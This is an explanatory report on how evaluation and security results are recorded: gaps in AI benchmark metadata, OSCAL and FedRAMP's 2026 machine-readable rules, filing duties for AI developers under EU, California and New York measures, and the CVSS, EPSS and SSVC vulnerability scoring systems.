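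An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with one scaffold and 42.2% with another. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, did better with the second scaffold than with the first. If a record named only the model, these results would look contradictory.

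### How much is missing

These comparisons were possible because someone had recorded the relevant details, which is unusual. On average across the repository's 31 formats, 100% of records include the model's name, 27% include the inference platform (the service that ran the model), and 23% include the temperature.

These are macro-averages, which give each format equal weight however many results it contains. If one format had 100 results with the platform filled in and another had 900 without it, the macro-average would be 50%, although only 10% of results had the information. When every result is weighted equally, the platform is missing or "unknown" for 98% of them. IBM Research mixes the two methods when it puts a 2% disclosure rate for platforms next to a rate of under 25% for temperature.

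Reuel and colleagues audited the gaps in more detail. Their Evaluation Cards combine Every Eval Ever records with benchmark descriptions and data about models, then calculate four signals for readers. The audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. Its basic unit is the triple, which consists of a model, a benchmark (or part of one) and a metric.

The reproducibility signal shows whether a record has the minimum information for rerunning a test. Ordinary tests need only the temperature and the length limit. Agent tests also need the harness, a plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 triples, 96.5% lacked at least one required item, and every agent triple lacked the plan and the limits. Even the other 3.5% may be hard to repeat, because the signal doesn't check for the hardware or the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a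 run.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both developers and third parties, the developers' records had an average of 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the third parties' records. The comparison is fairly convincing because it covers the same models and tests, but 180 pairs is a small part of the corpus.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting rather than to their platform, and they are probably mostly right. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) provide some independent support. They audited 55 papers on systems built from language models and found no controls on randomness in 75% of them. But about 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and some records may lack a temperature setting that the paper gives in an appendix.

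The project's website gives a lower figure than the audit. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results have an undisclosed setup item, across 134,652 triples. The site groups the items differently and counts only those that apply to a given test, so the lower figure doesn't show that reporting has improved.

The second signal, documentation completeness, is the share of 28 fields, such as purpose, scoring and limitations, that are filled in for each benchmark. The median is 10.7%, or three fields. Most of the fields come from benchmark cards, which a language model writes from papers and catalogues, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a card average 93% and the rest average 11%. The median benchmark has no card, so the 10.7% largely reflects how many cards have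 been written, and a benchmark with an excellent paper could still score 11% if it has no card.

Filling in most of the fields doesn't guarantee usable results either. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has entries in 26 of the 28 fields, yet 98% of its results lack a basic setting.

The provenance signal shows who reported a result and whether anyone else also reported it. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% have results from only one party. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the repository is incomplete and may lack safety results that developers published elsewhere.

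Comparability, the last signal, flags scores for the same triple that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement between parties, 7.2% and 51.9%, with different denominators:

- The 7.2% is a share of the model-benchmark pairs that more than one party reported. There are about 900 of these, and about 65 have a disagreement on at least one metric.
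- The 51.9% is a share of 181 metric groups, in which different organizations scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. The scores disagree in 94 of them.

The 181 groups could cover at most 181 of the 900 pairs, so more than 700 pairs apparently had no matching scores to compare. Those pairs still count towards the denominator of the 7.2%. The 51.9% is therefore a better guide to how often comparable results disagree, although the groups are few and not a random sample.

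Some of the disagreements may also be false alarms. The same model or benchmark often has several names, which software has to match. In samples of 200, the software matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some scores that seem to conflict may come from different tests. Reuel and colleagues cite MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", a name Meta gave to models of several sizes. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance, and on a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers is enough to cross it.

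### Adding thresholds and reasons

Every Eval Ever records describe results without setting a pass mark. An April 2026 proposal supplies one by extending OSCAL, the format that separates observations, risks and findings in security assessments. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, add 16 properties for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. Simplified, their example of a control for a credit-scoring system looks like this:

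```yaml
control-id: credit-data-bias
description: Compare outcome rates for women and men.
metric_key: disparate_impact
operator: ">="
threshold: 0.8
threshold_justification: EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)
risk_acceptance_criteria: residual DI >= 0.80 after mitigation
enforcement_mode: block
```

While a developer trains a model, software calculates a metric, compares it with a threshold and writes an OSCAL finding of "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The "block" setting means that a failure stops the training. The software also saves hashes of the data and a list of the programs used, which help an auditor check what went into the run.

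The justification field fills a gap in SCAP checklists, where a password threshold can appear without a reason for the number. But an entry may still justify little. The four-fifths rule in the example is a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. It may be a sensible standard for European lending, but the entry doesn't explain why. The reason can also disappear when the file moves to another tool, because a program that doesn't recognize the new properties will ignore them.

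Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the system on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. It reported a ratio of 0.818 between the sexes, which passes. But the article gives the underlying rates as 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and their ratio is 0.787, which fails. The article doesn't explain the difference. The ratio also depends on which outcome counts as positive. For the opposite outcome, the same rates give 0.90, which passes comfortably. A reader who saw only "satisfied" would have no reason to look into any of this.

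The age check failed, with a result of 0.286 against a threshold of 0.50, and the software automatically opened a risk and a repair task. The researchers also tested a medical-imaging system, but not a language model. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software.

Gemara, a set of formats from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), includes an *EvaluationLog* with a field for how confident the evaluator is in each result. That confidence is different from the statistical error in an Every Eval Ever record. An evaluator might measure a score precisely and still doubt that the procedure tested the requirement properly.

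The result, message, description and list of steps are mandatory. The fields for confidence, evidence and the number of steps completed are optional. An assessment can stop early after a failure, so a valid log could report that failure without showing how much of the procedure had run.

### What the formats leave open about safety

None of these formats shows that a system is safe. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 2 out of 1,000 attempts. A complete record would let someone else repeat the test and perhaps get a similar result. Whether 2 is too many depends on what the instructions make possible, how many people use the model, and whether the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would.

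Reuel and colleagues leave open whether a score is good enough, because the answer depends on the law and the use. They also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present thorough documentation as proof of a good evaluation. In the project's guide for policymakers, the EvalEval Coalition cautions that "absence of a result is not evidence of safety".

Batzner and colleagues chose their fields in a way that makes this kind of reasoning unlikely to appear in a record. They included a field only if a harness or publication already reported the information, and if most contributors thought it was necessary for interpreting or reusing a score and expected others to be able to supply it. These criteria keep the format practical but favour information that evaluators already write down. Under other proposals, such as STREAM and Audit Cards, assessors would report more of their reasoning.

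The OSCAL extension does have a field for why the remaining risk is acceptable. In the credit-scoring example, the entry just repeats the threshold.

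## Who files the records and who reads them

A company that fills in a structured record pays for the work, while most of the benefit goes to whoever reads it. Suppose a cloud provider had to spend $300,000 to turn its security documents into data, which could then save each of 30 federal agencies $20,000 in reading time. The agencies would save $600,000 in total, but the provider would gain nothing. The agencies would also need software that can read the files before they saved anything, and they have little reason to buy it while no provider files any. Each side can therefore wait indefinitely for the other, even if everyone agrees that the format is good.

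A large customer can break the deadlock by refusing to buy from vendors that don't file records. The US government tried this with SCAP in the 2000s and is trying it again with cloud security records.

### SCAP and the federal desktop

In 2007 the White House budget office ordered agencies to adopt standard secure settings, the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, on computers running Windows XP and Vista. In 2008 it told them to check those settings with SCAP tools that had passed NIST's validation programme. This gave companies that wanted to sell scanners to the government a reason to support the format, and agencies could use the results to show, as required, that their computers complied.

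The demand didn't spread far beyond the government. Charles Schmidt of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies, reviewed the results in *Spotlight on Standards* (Schmidt, 2019). He describes the US government as a major user but reports less adoption among commercial companies. Many security vendors had left SCAP out of their tools or supported it in ways that made it hard to exchange results with other vendors' tools. There were also gaps in the available checklists and tests, and long delays after a product's release before there was anything to assess it with.

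Incentives probably explain much of this. Fully portable results make it easier for a vendor's customers to switch to a competitor, so the vendor gains most by supporting the standard just well enough to pass validation. Tests are also expensive to write, and anyone can use a public test without paying for it. The federal mandate created buyers for scanners but did much less to reward people who kept the tests up to date.

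Schmidt wrote as work began on SCAP version 2, which was supposed to replace periodic scans with real-time assessment. Seven years later, SCAP has reached only version 1.4.

### OSCAL's missing submissions

OSCAL had a government sponsor from the start. FedRAMP says it began working on the format with NIST in 2016, although *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a slide presentation from the non-profit OSCAL Foundation, which promotes the format, gives 2018. The first full version came out in 2021, and cloud providers first submitted OSCAL files to FedRAMP in 2022.

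Three years later the submissions had stopped. In 2025 FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations under Rev5, its older route, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls, and none of them used OSCAL. FedRAMP blames a lack of interest from industry, which it says is usually quick to adopt anything that reduces cost, complexity and risk.

That explanation leaves out FedRAMP's own role. The OSCAL Foundation lists an OSCAL "fresh start" at FedRAMP's programme office in 2024, followed by a "shut down" in 2025. A provider that saw this would have had good reason not to spend money on the format, so the zero for 2025 does not reliably measure what companies thought of it.

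The pilot of FedRAMP 20x, the newer route, is more informative because participants had to submit machine-readable material. Yet none of the formal participants in the first phase structured it with OSCAL. They were already producing the data, so their reluctance must have had more to do with OSCAL itself. Feedback collected by the foundation supports this, as people considered the format technically viable but too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools. They valued its flexibility but complained that it made the format ambiguous.

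### From the January proposal to the June rules

FedRAMP called the stand-off a "chicken or the egg problem" in its January 2026 proposal, RFC-0024, and decided that providers should move first, because agencies could not use structured records that didn't exist. Providers would have to produce the records even if agencies at first only turned them back into traditional documents.

Under the proposal, FedRAMP would put machine-readable applications in a faster queue, with a target of 30 days for the final review instead of 90, and list those services higher in its public marketplace. From September 30, 2026, it would reject new Rev5 applications that weren't machine-readable. Existing services would have to convert at their next annual assessment, and those that didn't would lose their certification a year later. Providers wouldn't have to use OSCAL. Any five certified providers could agree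 on their own public format, and FedRAMP would drop any format that nobody adopted within a year.

Commenters asked almost unanimously for more time, and in March FedRAMP granted it. FedRAMP also limited the requirement for comprehensive machine-readable data to Class D, the most demanding of its four certification classes. Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels, and Class A is a new entry level. Providers in the other classes could file most of their material as semi-structured text, though no longer as Word or Excel files.

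The final version came in June with the Consolidated Rules for 2026. It replaces the old security plan with a "Security Decision Record". FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the record in both JSON, a common data format, and a form that people can read. The requirement covers Classes B, C and D, so more providers must file structured records than the March notice suggested. But the structure is looser. FedRAMP (2026) describes its JSON schemas as "lightweight and flexible", with a minimum set of fields that providers can add to. OSCAL remains an option in some cases, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*.

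| Rev5 services | January proposal | March outcome | June rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applications | Approved machine-readable format from September 30, 2026 | Semi-structured text from January 1, 2027 (Classes A–C); full machine-readable data from May 1, 2027 (Class D) | JSON record from January 1, 2027 (Classes B–D) |
| Existing certifications | At the next annual assessment after September 30, 2026 | At or before the next annual assessment, with a November 1, 2027 milestone | JSON record from August 1, 2027, followed by a grace period |
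| Loss of certification | After September 30, 2027 | Corrective action each quarter, with no date for revocation | February 1, 2028, at the latest |

FedRAMP had proposed a deadline of September 30, 2026, but it did not take effect. FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* lists no milestone between August 31, when the 20x route opened for Classes B and C, and January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, a company can still apply under Rev5 without a JSON record.

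The requirement for new Rev5 applications will also be short-lived, applying for just over five months before FedRAMP stops accepting them on June 11, 2027. The bigger test is whether services that already have a Rev5 certification, of which there were more than 500 in March 2026, convert their records. Their certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028 if they follow the new rules. FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* rules out extensions to the grace periods, but a provider that loses its certification can regain it by showing that it complies. After the changes between January and June, some providers may reasonably wonder whether the dates will move again.

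Conversion will cost them money, and FedRAMP won't supply the software. FedRAMP estimates that building and running such tools would take several years and at least three to five times its present budget. It expects companies and non-profits, including the OSCAL Foundation, to do the work.

For each Rev5 control, the provider must choose one of five statuses: implemented, partially implemented, planned, alternative implementation or not applicable. Security plan forms in 1989 offered nearly the same choices. But the new record also requires the provider to describe how it checks that the safeguard suits its purpose and works as intended, and an independent assessor must check both. The record includes the assessor's comments and any replies from the provider. If a provider doesn't follow one of FedRAMP's own rules, it must explain why and describe the resulting risk to customers. A busy manager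 could still fill all this with boilerplate, but it would have to satisfy an assessor.

### Key Security Indicators

The 20x route departs further from the old plans. Its main unit is the Key Security Indicator, a one-sentence description of a result that the provider should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46, five of them optional. One is that "modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored". All but one point to related controls in NIST's catalogue, but the provider decides how to show that it has achieved the result. According to *Time for a Change*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, providers are largely expected under the rules to "define and justify their own security methods".

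FedRAMP has changed its mind several times about how much of this a provider must check automatically:

- For the first pilot, in 2025, FedRAMP asked for automated validation "whenever possible".
- The second pilot, which ended in March 2026, required it for at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.
- The current rules set a number of automated methods for each indicator. FedRAMP makes them optional for Class A, recommends at least one for Class B, and requires at least two for Class C and four for Class D.

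For Class C, the 41 required indicators would need 82 automated methods, unless one method can serve several indicators. Providers in this class must also supply daily results for up to the past year. This is a big change from updating a document before the annual audit.

Automation suits some indicators much better than others. It works well for limits on network traffic, where a provider could have one program read the firewall rules every hour and another try to connect from outside. If the rules look correct but the connection succeeds, the provider has found a problem that either check alone might have missed.

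It is harder to think of two good programs for the indicator on "executive support for achieving the provider's security goals". A program could count the meetings where executives discussed security, but the count wouldn't show whether they listened. During the pilots, a provider at the low level could submit its own statement about its security staff and budget. At the moderate level, FedRAMP wanted automated evidence that security staff took part in common operations. That evidence might be a count of the changes they approved. A machine-generated count is hard to dispute, but it would be the same if they had approved those changes without reading them.

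By a count of the published wording, 27 of FedRAMP's 46 indicators require somebody to review something, such as training, logs, recovery plans or security investments. Software can usually confirm that a review took place, but not that the reviewer learned anything from it, which is presumably what FedRAMP cares about. The rules partly allow for this by letting a provider explain why it has no measure for an indicator, or have someone verify that a particular measure doesn't need automation.

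FedRAMP's first 20x pilot attracted 26 complete packages between May and August 2025, and FedRAMP managed to review half of them before the pilot ended. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the packages ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". The largest group of applicants sold compliance software. Unlike most cloud providers, these companies can use the records to advertise their product, so the demand, though real, may not be typical.

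The second pilot received 14 qualifying submissions. In a recap of its own programme, FedRAMP (2026) credits the approach with freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative security". The recap is more useful on what made reviews faster. Consistent data files helped, but so did short explanations of what each piece of evidence was for, clear definitions of failure, and assessors who read the code behind the automated checks. Assessors also complained that they didn't know how deeply they were supposed to test, a problem the data format did not solve.

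By November 3, 2026, FedRAMP had issued eight full 20x certifications. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that seven were in Class A, where automated methods are optional. The eighth, the first in Class C, went to the AI search company Perplexity. So one service has been fully certified so far under the rule requiring two automated methods per indicator, although more than two dozen services hold certifications from the pilots and nearly 100 products have started the process.

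### Who reads the records

FedRAMP has done more to make providers file records than to find out whether agencies read them. Will quotes FedRAMP as saying that agencies already make wide use of services from the pilots, but that it "unfortunately lacks the necessary data" to demonstrate this. Even good usage figures would show only that agencies were buying the services. An agency can rely on the certificate when it buys a service and never open the record behind it.

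The new rules should make it easier to see who reads the records. Under FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026), providers keep their records in a "trust center", an online store that must let agencies' software fetch everything directly. The trust center must log each access and keep a list of the agency users and systems with access, which FedRAMP can request. These logs could eventually show which agencies download records and how often, but not whether a download affected a decision. The trust center is required to keep summaries of access for only six months.

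A May 2026 preview of FedRAMP's rules, marked as needing review, would require agencies to have tools that can take in both OSCAL and JSON (FedRAMP, 2026). Agencies would also have to review every regular report from a provider and tell FedRAMP about any concern serious enough that they might stop using the service. The draft would therefore place duties on the agencies that read the records as well as the providers that file them. But an agency could meet the software requirement by buying a product and never using it.

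Other people see much less. Providers must publish basic facts about a service, such as what it includes and who assessed it, but the full record usually remains their intellectual property. They may publish more if they think it is safe. They can also refuse an agency's request for access, provided they notify FedRAMP within five business days. An independent researcher who suspects a problem has no right to the evidence. FedRAMP has an obvious reason to limit access, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. The budget office had the same worry about the plans in 1989. But limiting access also means that fewer people can notice when a record is wrong.

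### A form that the government stopped requiring

In January 2026, while FedRAMP was proposing more structured records, the White House budget office dropped a 2022 requirement that agencies obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed NIST's practices for secure development. The office argued in Memo M-26-05 that the requirement had put compliance ahead of security. Agencies can still ask for the statements.

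SAFECode, an industry association for software security, replied that the attestation had not been especially burdensome. This is a surprising defence from the side that had to do the paperwork, but it doesn't really answer the memo, because a form can be easy to fill in and still give the reader very little information. A signature shows that a company is willing to make a claim, and perhaps to face legal consequences if the claim is false. But it contains no observation that an agency could check, and signed forms from different companies would look much the same.

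The attestation also shows that cost alone does not explain adoption. If SAFECode is right, producers could easily afford to file. The government dropped the mandate because it no longer thought the result was worth having. Making OSCAL or JSON records cheaper to produce would not prevent the government from dropping them too if agencies found no use for them.

### What AI developers have to file

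AI developers have so far had little reason to publish complete records voluntarily, and most public results lack the settings needed to repeat a test. Several governments now require or request information about the most capable models, mostly through documents, incident reports or access to the models.

| Measure | What goes to the government | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety framework, a report on each covered model and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
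| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US voluntary framework | Access to top models before release | The federal government |

The EU code is the most demanding of these for evaluation results. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Most large Western developers signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory whose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk must send the AI Office a report that describes its evaluations and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report should include a small random sample of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant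 evaluations, and the AI Office can ask for more.

The code also has a standard documentation form for general-purpose models, with fixed fields for details such as the model's size and training. Of these measures, this form is the closest to a common record. But it is designed for people to fill in, has no data schema, and doesn't cover evaluation results in any detail. Two developers could describe the same safety test in very different ways and both satisfy the code.

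California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report with summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law sets no data format for these filings or the published reports. It exempts the filings from public records requests, so outsiders have to rely on what developers choose to put in the published reports.

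New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It doesn't prescribe a data format for evaluation results either.

The federal arrangement is the hardest to assess. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That access could be more useful than any filed record, because officials could run their own tests. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what developers hand over, or in what form.

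The recipients differ in what they can do with the records. The AI Office has a unit for AI safety, and the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. From August 2026, the Commission could also demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. California chose an agency that usually handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. New York's department has long experience of examining banks and insurers, but its AI office is new. None of the three published measures requires the recipient to have software for comparing one developer's filings with another's, and such software could compare little in prose reports.

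Only a few large developers file these reports, so officials can probably read them all, and prose leaves room for reasoning that a schema might exclude. But officials will have difficulty telling whether a new model is riskier than the last one, or whether two companies ran the same test. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of incident reports every year, and will have to assemble it from whatever the developers send.

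## What a severity score keeps and what it drops

Officials may be able to read every safety report from AI developers, but security teams can't read about every software flaw. Abdullahi reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) that new entries in the CVE catalogue of software flaws passed 100,000 this year. Teams therefore sort flaws by a score before reading about them, usually the base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, maintains the system.

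### From eight answers to 9.8

To produce a base score, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Take the imaginary mail program from earlier, in which a crafted message lets an attacker run code. Suppose that the attacker needs no account and no help from a user, and gains complete control of the program and its data. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, the answers are:

| Metric | Question | Answer | Constant |
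|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where can the attacker strike from? | Across a network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | No | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must somebody else do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Scope | Does the damage cross a security boundary? | No | Selects the formula |
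| Confidentiality | How much secret data leaks? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| Availability | How much of the service can the attacker shut down? | High | 0.56 |

The last three answers give the impact, and the first four give the exploitability:

```
combined loss  = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915
impact         = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
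exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
base score     = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8
```

FIRST calls scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. It requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers too, as a line of text called a vector. In the mail flaw's vector, `AV:N` stands for an attack across a network and `C:H` for a high impact on confidentiality.

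The multipliers 6.42 and 8.22 come from fitting the formula to people's judgements of severity, not from measurement. FIRST's working group sorted real flaws into severity levels, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw it considered high could score as low as 6.6.

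Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote a 2018 critique that called the formula unjustified, and later helped to test it. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022), Mell, Spring and colleagues asked 12 of the system's maintainers to compare 66 vectors that cover 90% of the flaws in NVD. The official scores differed by an average of 0.13 points, and at most 0.40, from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined opinion. This is good evidence that the formula matches its maintainers' views on severity. It doesn't show that those views are right or that other people fill in the eight answers correctly.

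The score loses some information even when the answers are correct, because there are 2,592 possible vectors but only 101 possible scores. The mail flaw would score 7.5 if it only let an attacker read every message. It would also score 7.5 if it only let an attacker crash the server, because the formula gives secrecy and availability the same weight. A law firm and an emergency call centre would probably rank those two flaws differently, but they would need the vector to tell them apart.

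Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaces the formula with a lookup table based on experts' comparisons of 270 groups of vectors. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, it also drops the scope metric, adds one for attack requirements, and rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. A score based on the base metrics alone is labeled CVSS-B to distinguish it from scores that account for threats or the local environment.

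### What the 9.8 leaves out

The mail flaw scores 9.8 whether it is on a test machine in a locked room or a hospital's main server, and whether or not anyone has ever exploited it. This is deliberate, because the base score is supposed to describe the flaw itself and assumes a reasonable worst case for everything else.

CVSS has optional metrics for the rest. In version 3.1, temporal metrics adjust the score for the state of exploit code and patches, but only slightly. With an official patch available, the mail flaw scores 8.5 if no exploit code exists and 9.4 if a worm is spreading through it.

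Environmental metrics change the score more. If an attacker could reach the test machine only from its isolated network, and the owner cares little about its data or whether it keeps running, the score falls from 9.8 to 6.9. For a very important payment server, it stays at 9.8.

But somebody has to calculate these adjustments, and a public database can't account for where each copy of a program runs. NVD stated in 2020 that it provided neither temporal nor environmental scores. So security teams often see only the base score.

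### How a description became a queue

In 2007 the payment card industry adopted CVSS for its security standard. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), merchants that process cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Many organizations have a similar internal rule, such as "fix everything above 7".

It's easy to see why, since every scored flaw already has the number, an auditor can check compliance in minutes, and a manager who followed the rule is hard to blame. But a team with 500 flaws above 7 can't fix them all this week, so it starts with the highest scores. It may then patch a 9.8 on the test machine before a 7.5 that criminals are already exploiting on the payment server. This can happen without anyone deciding that exploitation doesn't matter, because the rule doesn't account for it.

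FIRST never endorsed this, and the same guide warns that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute complained that many organizations used it alone anyway, as TechTarget reported in *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. The warning seems to have had limited effect. In a later survey of CVSS users, 59% used it to set priorities, while only 55% used either kind of optional score at work.

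### When raters disagree

That survey, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), also tested whether people answer the eight questions consistently. Its 196 participants used CVSS to rate flaws and had an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each person rated four real flaws or weaknesses from a set of eight, and the researchers compared many of the answers with FIRST's published examples.

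One flaw in Adobe Acrobat lets an attacker take over when the victim opens a malicious PDF. About 60% of raters called the attack local, which matches FIRST's guidance, and 40% called it a network attack, presumably because PDFs often arrive by email. Another flaw lets an attacker plant code on a web page, where it runs in visitors' browsers. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of raters did, and agreement on that question was barely better than chance.

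Raters agreed less on Scope, splitting about 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers examined it. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses". Most raters chose "unchanged", even for the two flaws where FIRST's examples indicate "changed".

These disagreements can decide whether a flaw gets fixed. A flaw that leaks all of a program's data over the network scores 7.5 if the rater thinks no user has to do anything, and 6.5 if the rater counts visiting a page as interaction. Under the "above 7" rule, the lower score takes it off the list. That one-point gap is much larger than the formula's average error of 0.13 points, so a better formula wouldn't help much.

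Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, along with two that were new to them. The commonly quoted figure of 68% is the share of these participants who gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. If each rating has a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people will change at least one of two, so the inconsistency was probably widespread rather than limited to a few careless raters. Of the changed ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, which looks more like noise than a shift in opinion.

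The 43% probably overstates the problem for an average flaw. The researchers chose cases that experts had found difficult, and two of the four repeated items were weaknesses that arguably don't deserve a score. Participants also worked alone, whereas 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But the difficult cases included some of the most common and damaging types of flaw.

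Earlier studies also found disagreement over scores. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people rated flaws under version 2 and 38% of their ratings differed in severity from NVD's. In a 2020 study by Allodi and colleagues, 73 people rated 30 flaws under version 3. Computer science students did worse than security students and professionals, but scores varied widely even within the better groups.

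Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy in the 2023 study. Participants who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. One participant chose "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score, because the honest answers gave a number that seemed too high. That person may well have been right about the severity, but anyone who reads the vector will wrongly conclude that an attacker needs physical access.

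A second score would expose some of these problems, but NIST no longer routinely adds its own when someone else has supplied one. A score also can't show that the flaw exists, and some fabricated flaws have received critical scores.

### Estimating the chance of an attack

One response to these problems is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also published by FIRST, which directly estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Its statistical model learns from past attacks which features of a flaw, such as published exploit code, tend to precede exploitation. The estimates change daily as new information arrives.

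Suppose EPSS gives the mail flaw a 0.5% probability of being exploited, and gives a flaw with a base score of 6.5 a 40% probability. A team that sorts by severity would fix the mail flaw first and might never reach the other. Anyone with good data on attacks can also check whether EPSS's probabilities are accurate, which isn't possible with severity scores. If 1,000 flaws each have a probability of 0.5%, attackers should exploit about five of them.

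But the model can learn only from detected attacks, so it may miss a flaw that a government uses quietly against a few targets. The estimate also covers the whole world, so the test machine and the payment server again get the same number. And it leaves out the damage an attack would do. A 0.5% chance may be tolerable for a mail server but much too high for a hospital's drug pumps.

### A decision that keeps its reasons

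Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) does without a score. It comes from Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the institute whose researchers criticized CVSS. The version for organizations that install patches, set out in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, asks four questions:

1. Is there public exploit code, or evidence of real attacks?
2. How exposed is the system?
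3. Can attackers automate the attack?
4. How badly would a successful attack harm people or the organization's work?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means waiting for regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, working overtime if necessary. "Immediate" can mean stopping normal operations to apply the fix.

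Assume that attackers can automate the attack on the mail program. The test machine has small exposure and low human impact. The payment server is open to the internet, and its failure would stop an essential service and cause some financial harm, which counts as high impact. The same 9.8 flaw then gives six results:

| Exploitation | Isolated test machine | Public payment server |
|---|---|---|
| None known | Defer | Scheduled |
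| Public exploit code | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Active attacks | Scheduled | Immediate |

A simplified record for the test machine during active attacks might look like this:

```yaml
exploitation: active
exposure: small
automatable: yes
human_impact: low
decision: scheduled
```

If someone later connects the machine to the internet, a reader can see that the exposure answer is out of date. Changing it to "open" raises the decision to "out-of-cycle".

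Like SSVC, a CVSS vector preserves the individual answers behind the result. SSVC's advantage is only that it covers factors the CVSS base score leaves out and that its result is an action, which readers can't mistake for a measurement.

It still relies on judgement. If an analyst thinks the payment server's failure would cause negligible financial harm, the impact falls to medium and "immediate" becomes "out-of-cycle". CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees* describes a pilot in which analysts had to document each answer and the evidence for it. If two analysts reach different decisions, they can then find the exact question they disagree on. The record above contains no such evidence, and an organization that saves only the answers will lose this benefit.

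Comparing organizations may also be harder. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* allows two teams to give the same answers and choose different priorities, provided that each documents its choice and applies it consistently. This accommodates differences in how much risk organizations can tolerate, but an overseer can't compare them simply by counting their "immediate" decisions.

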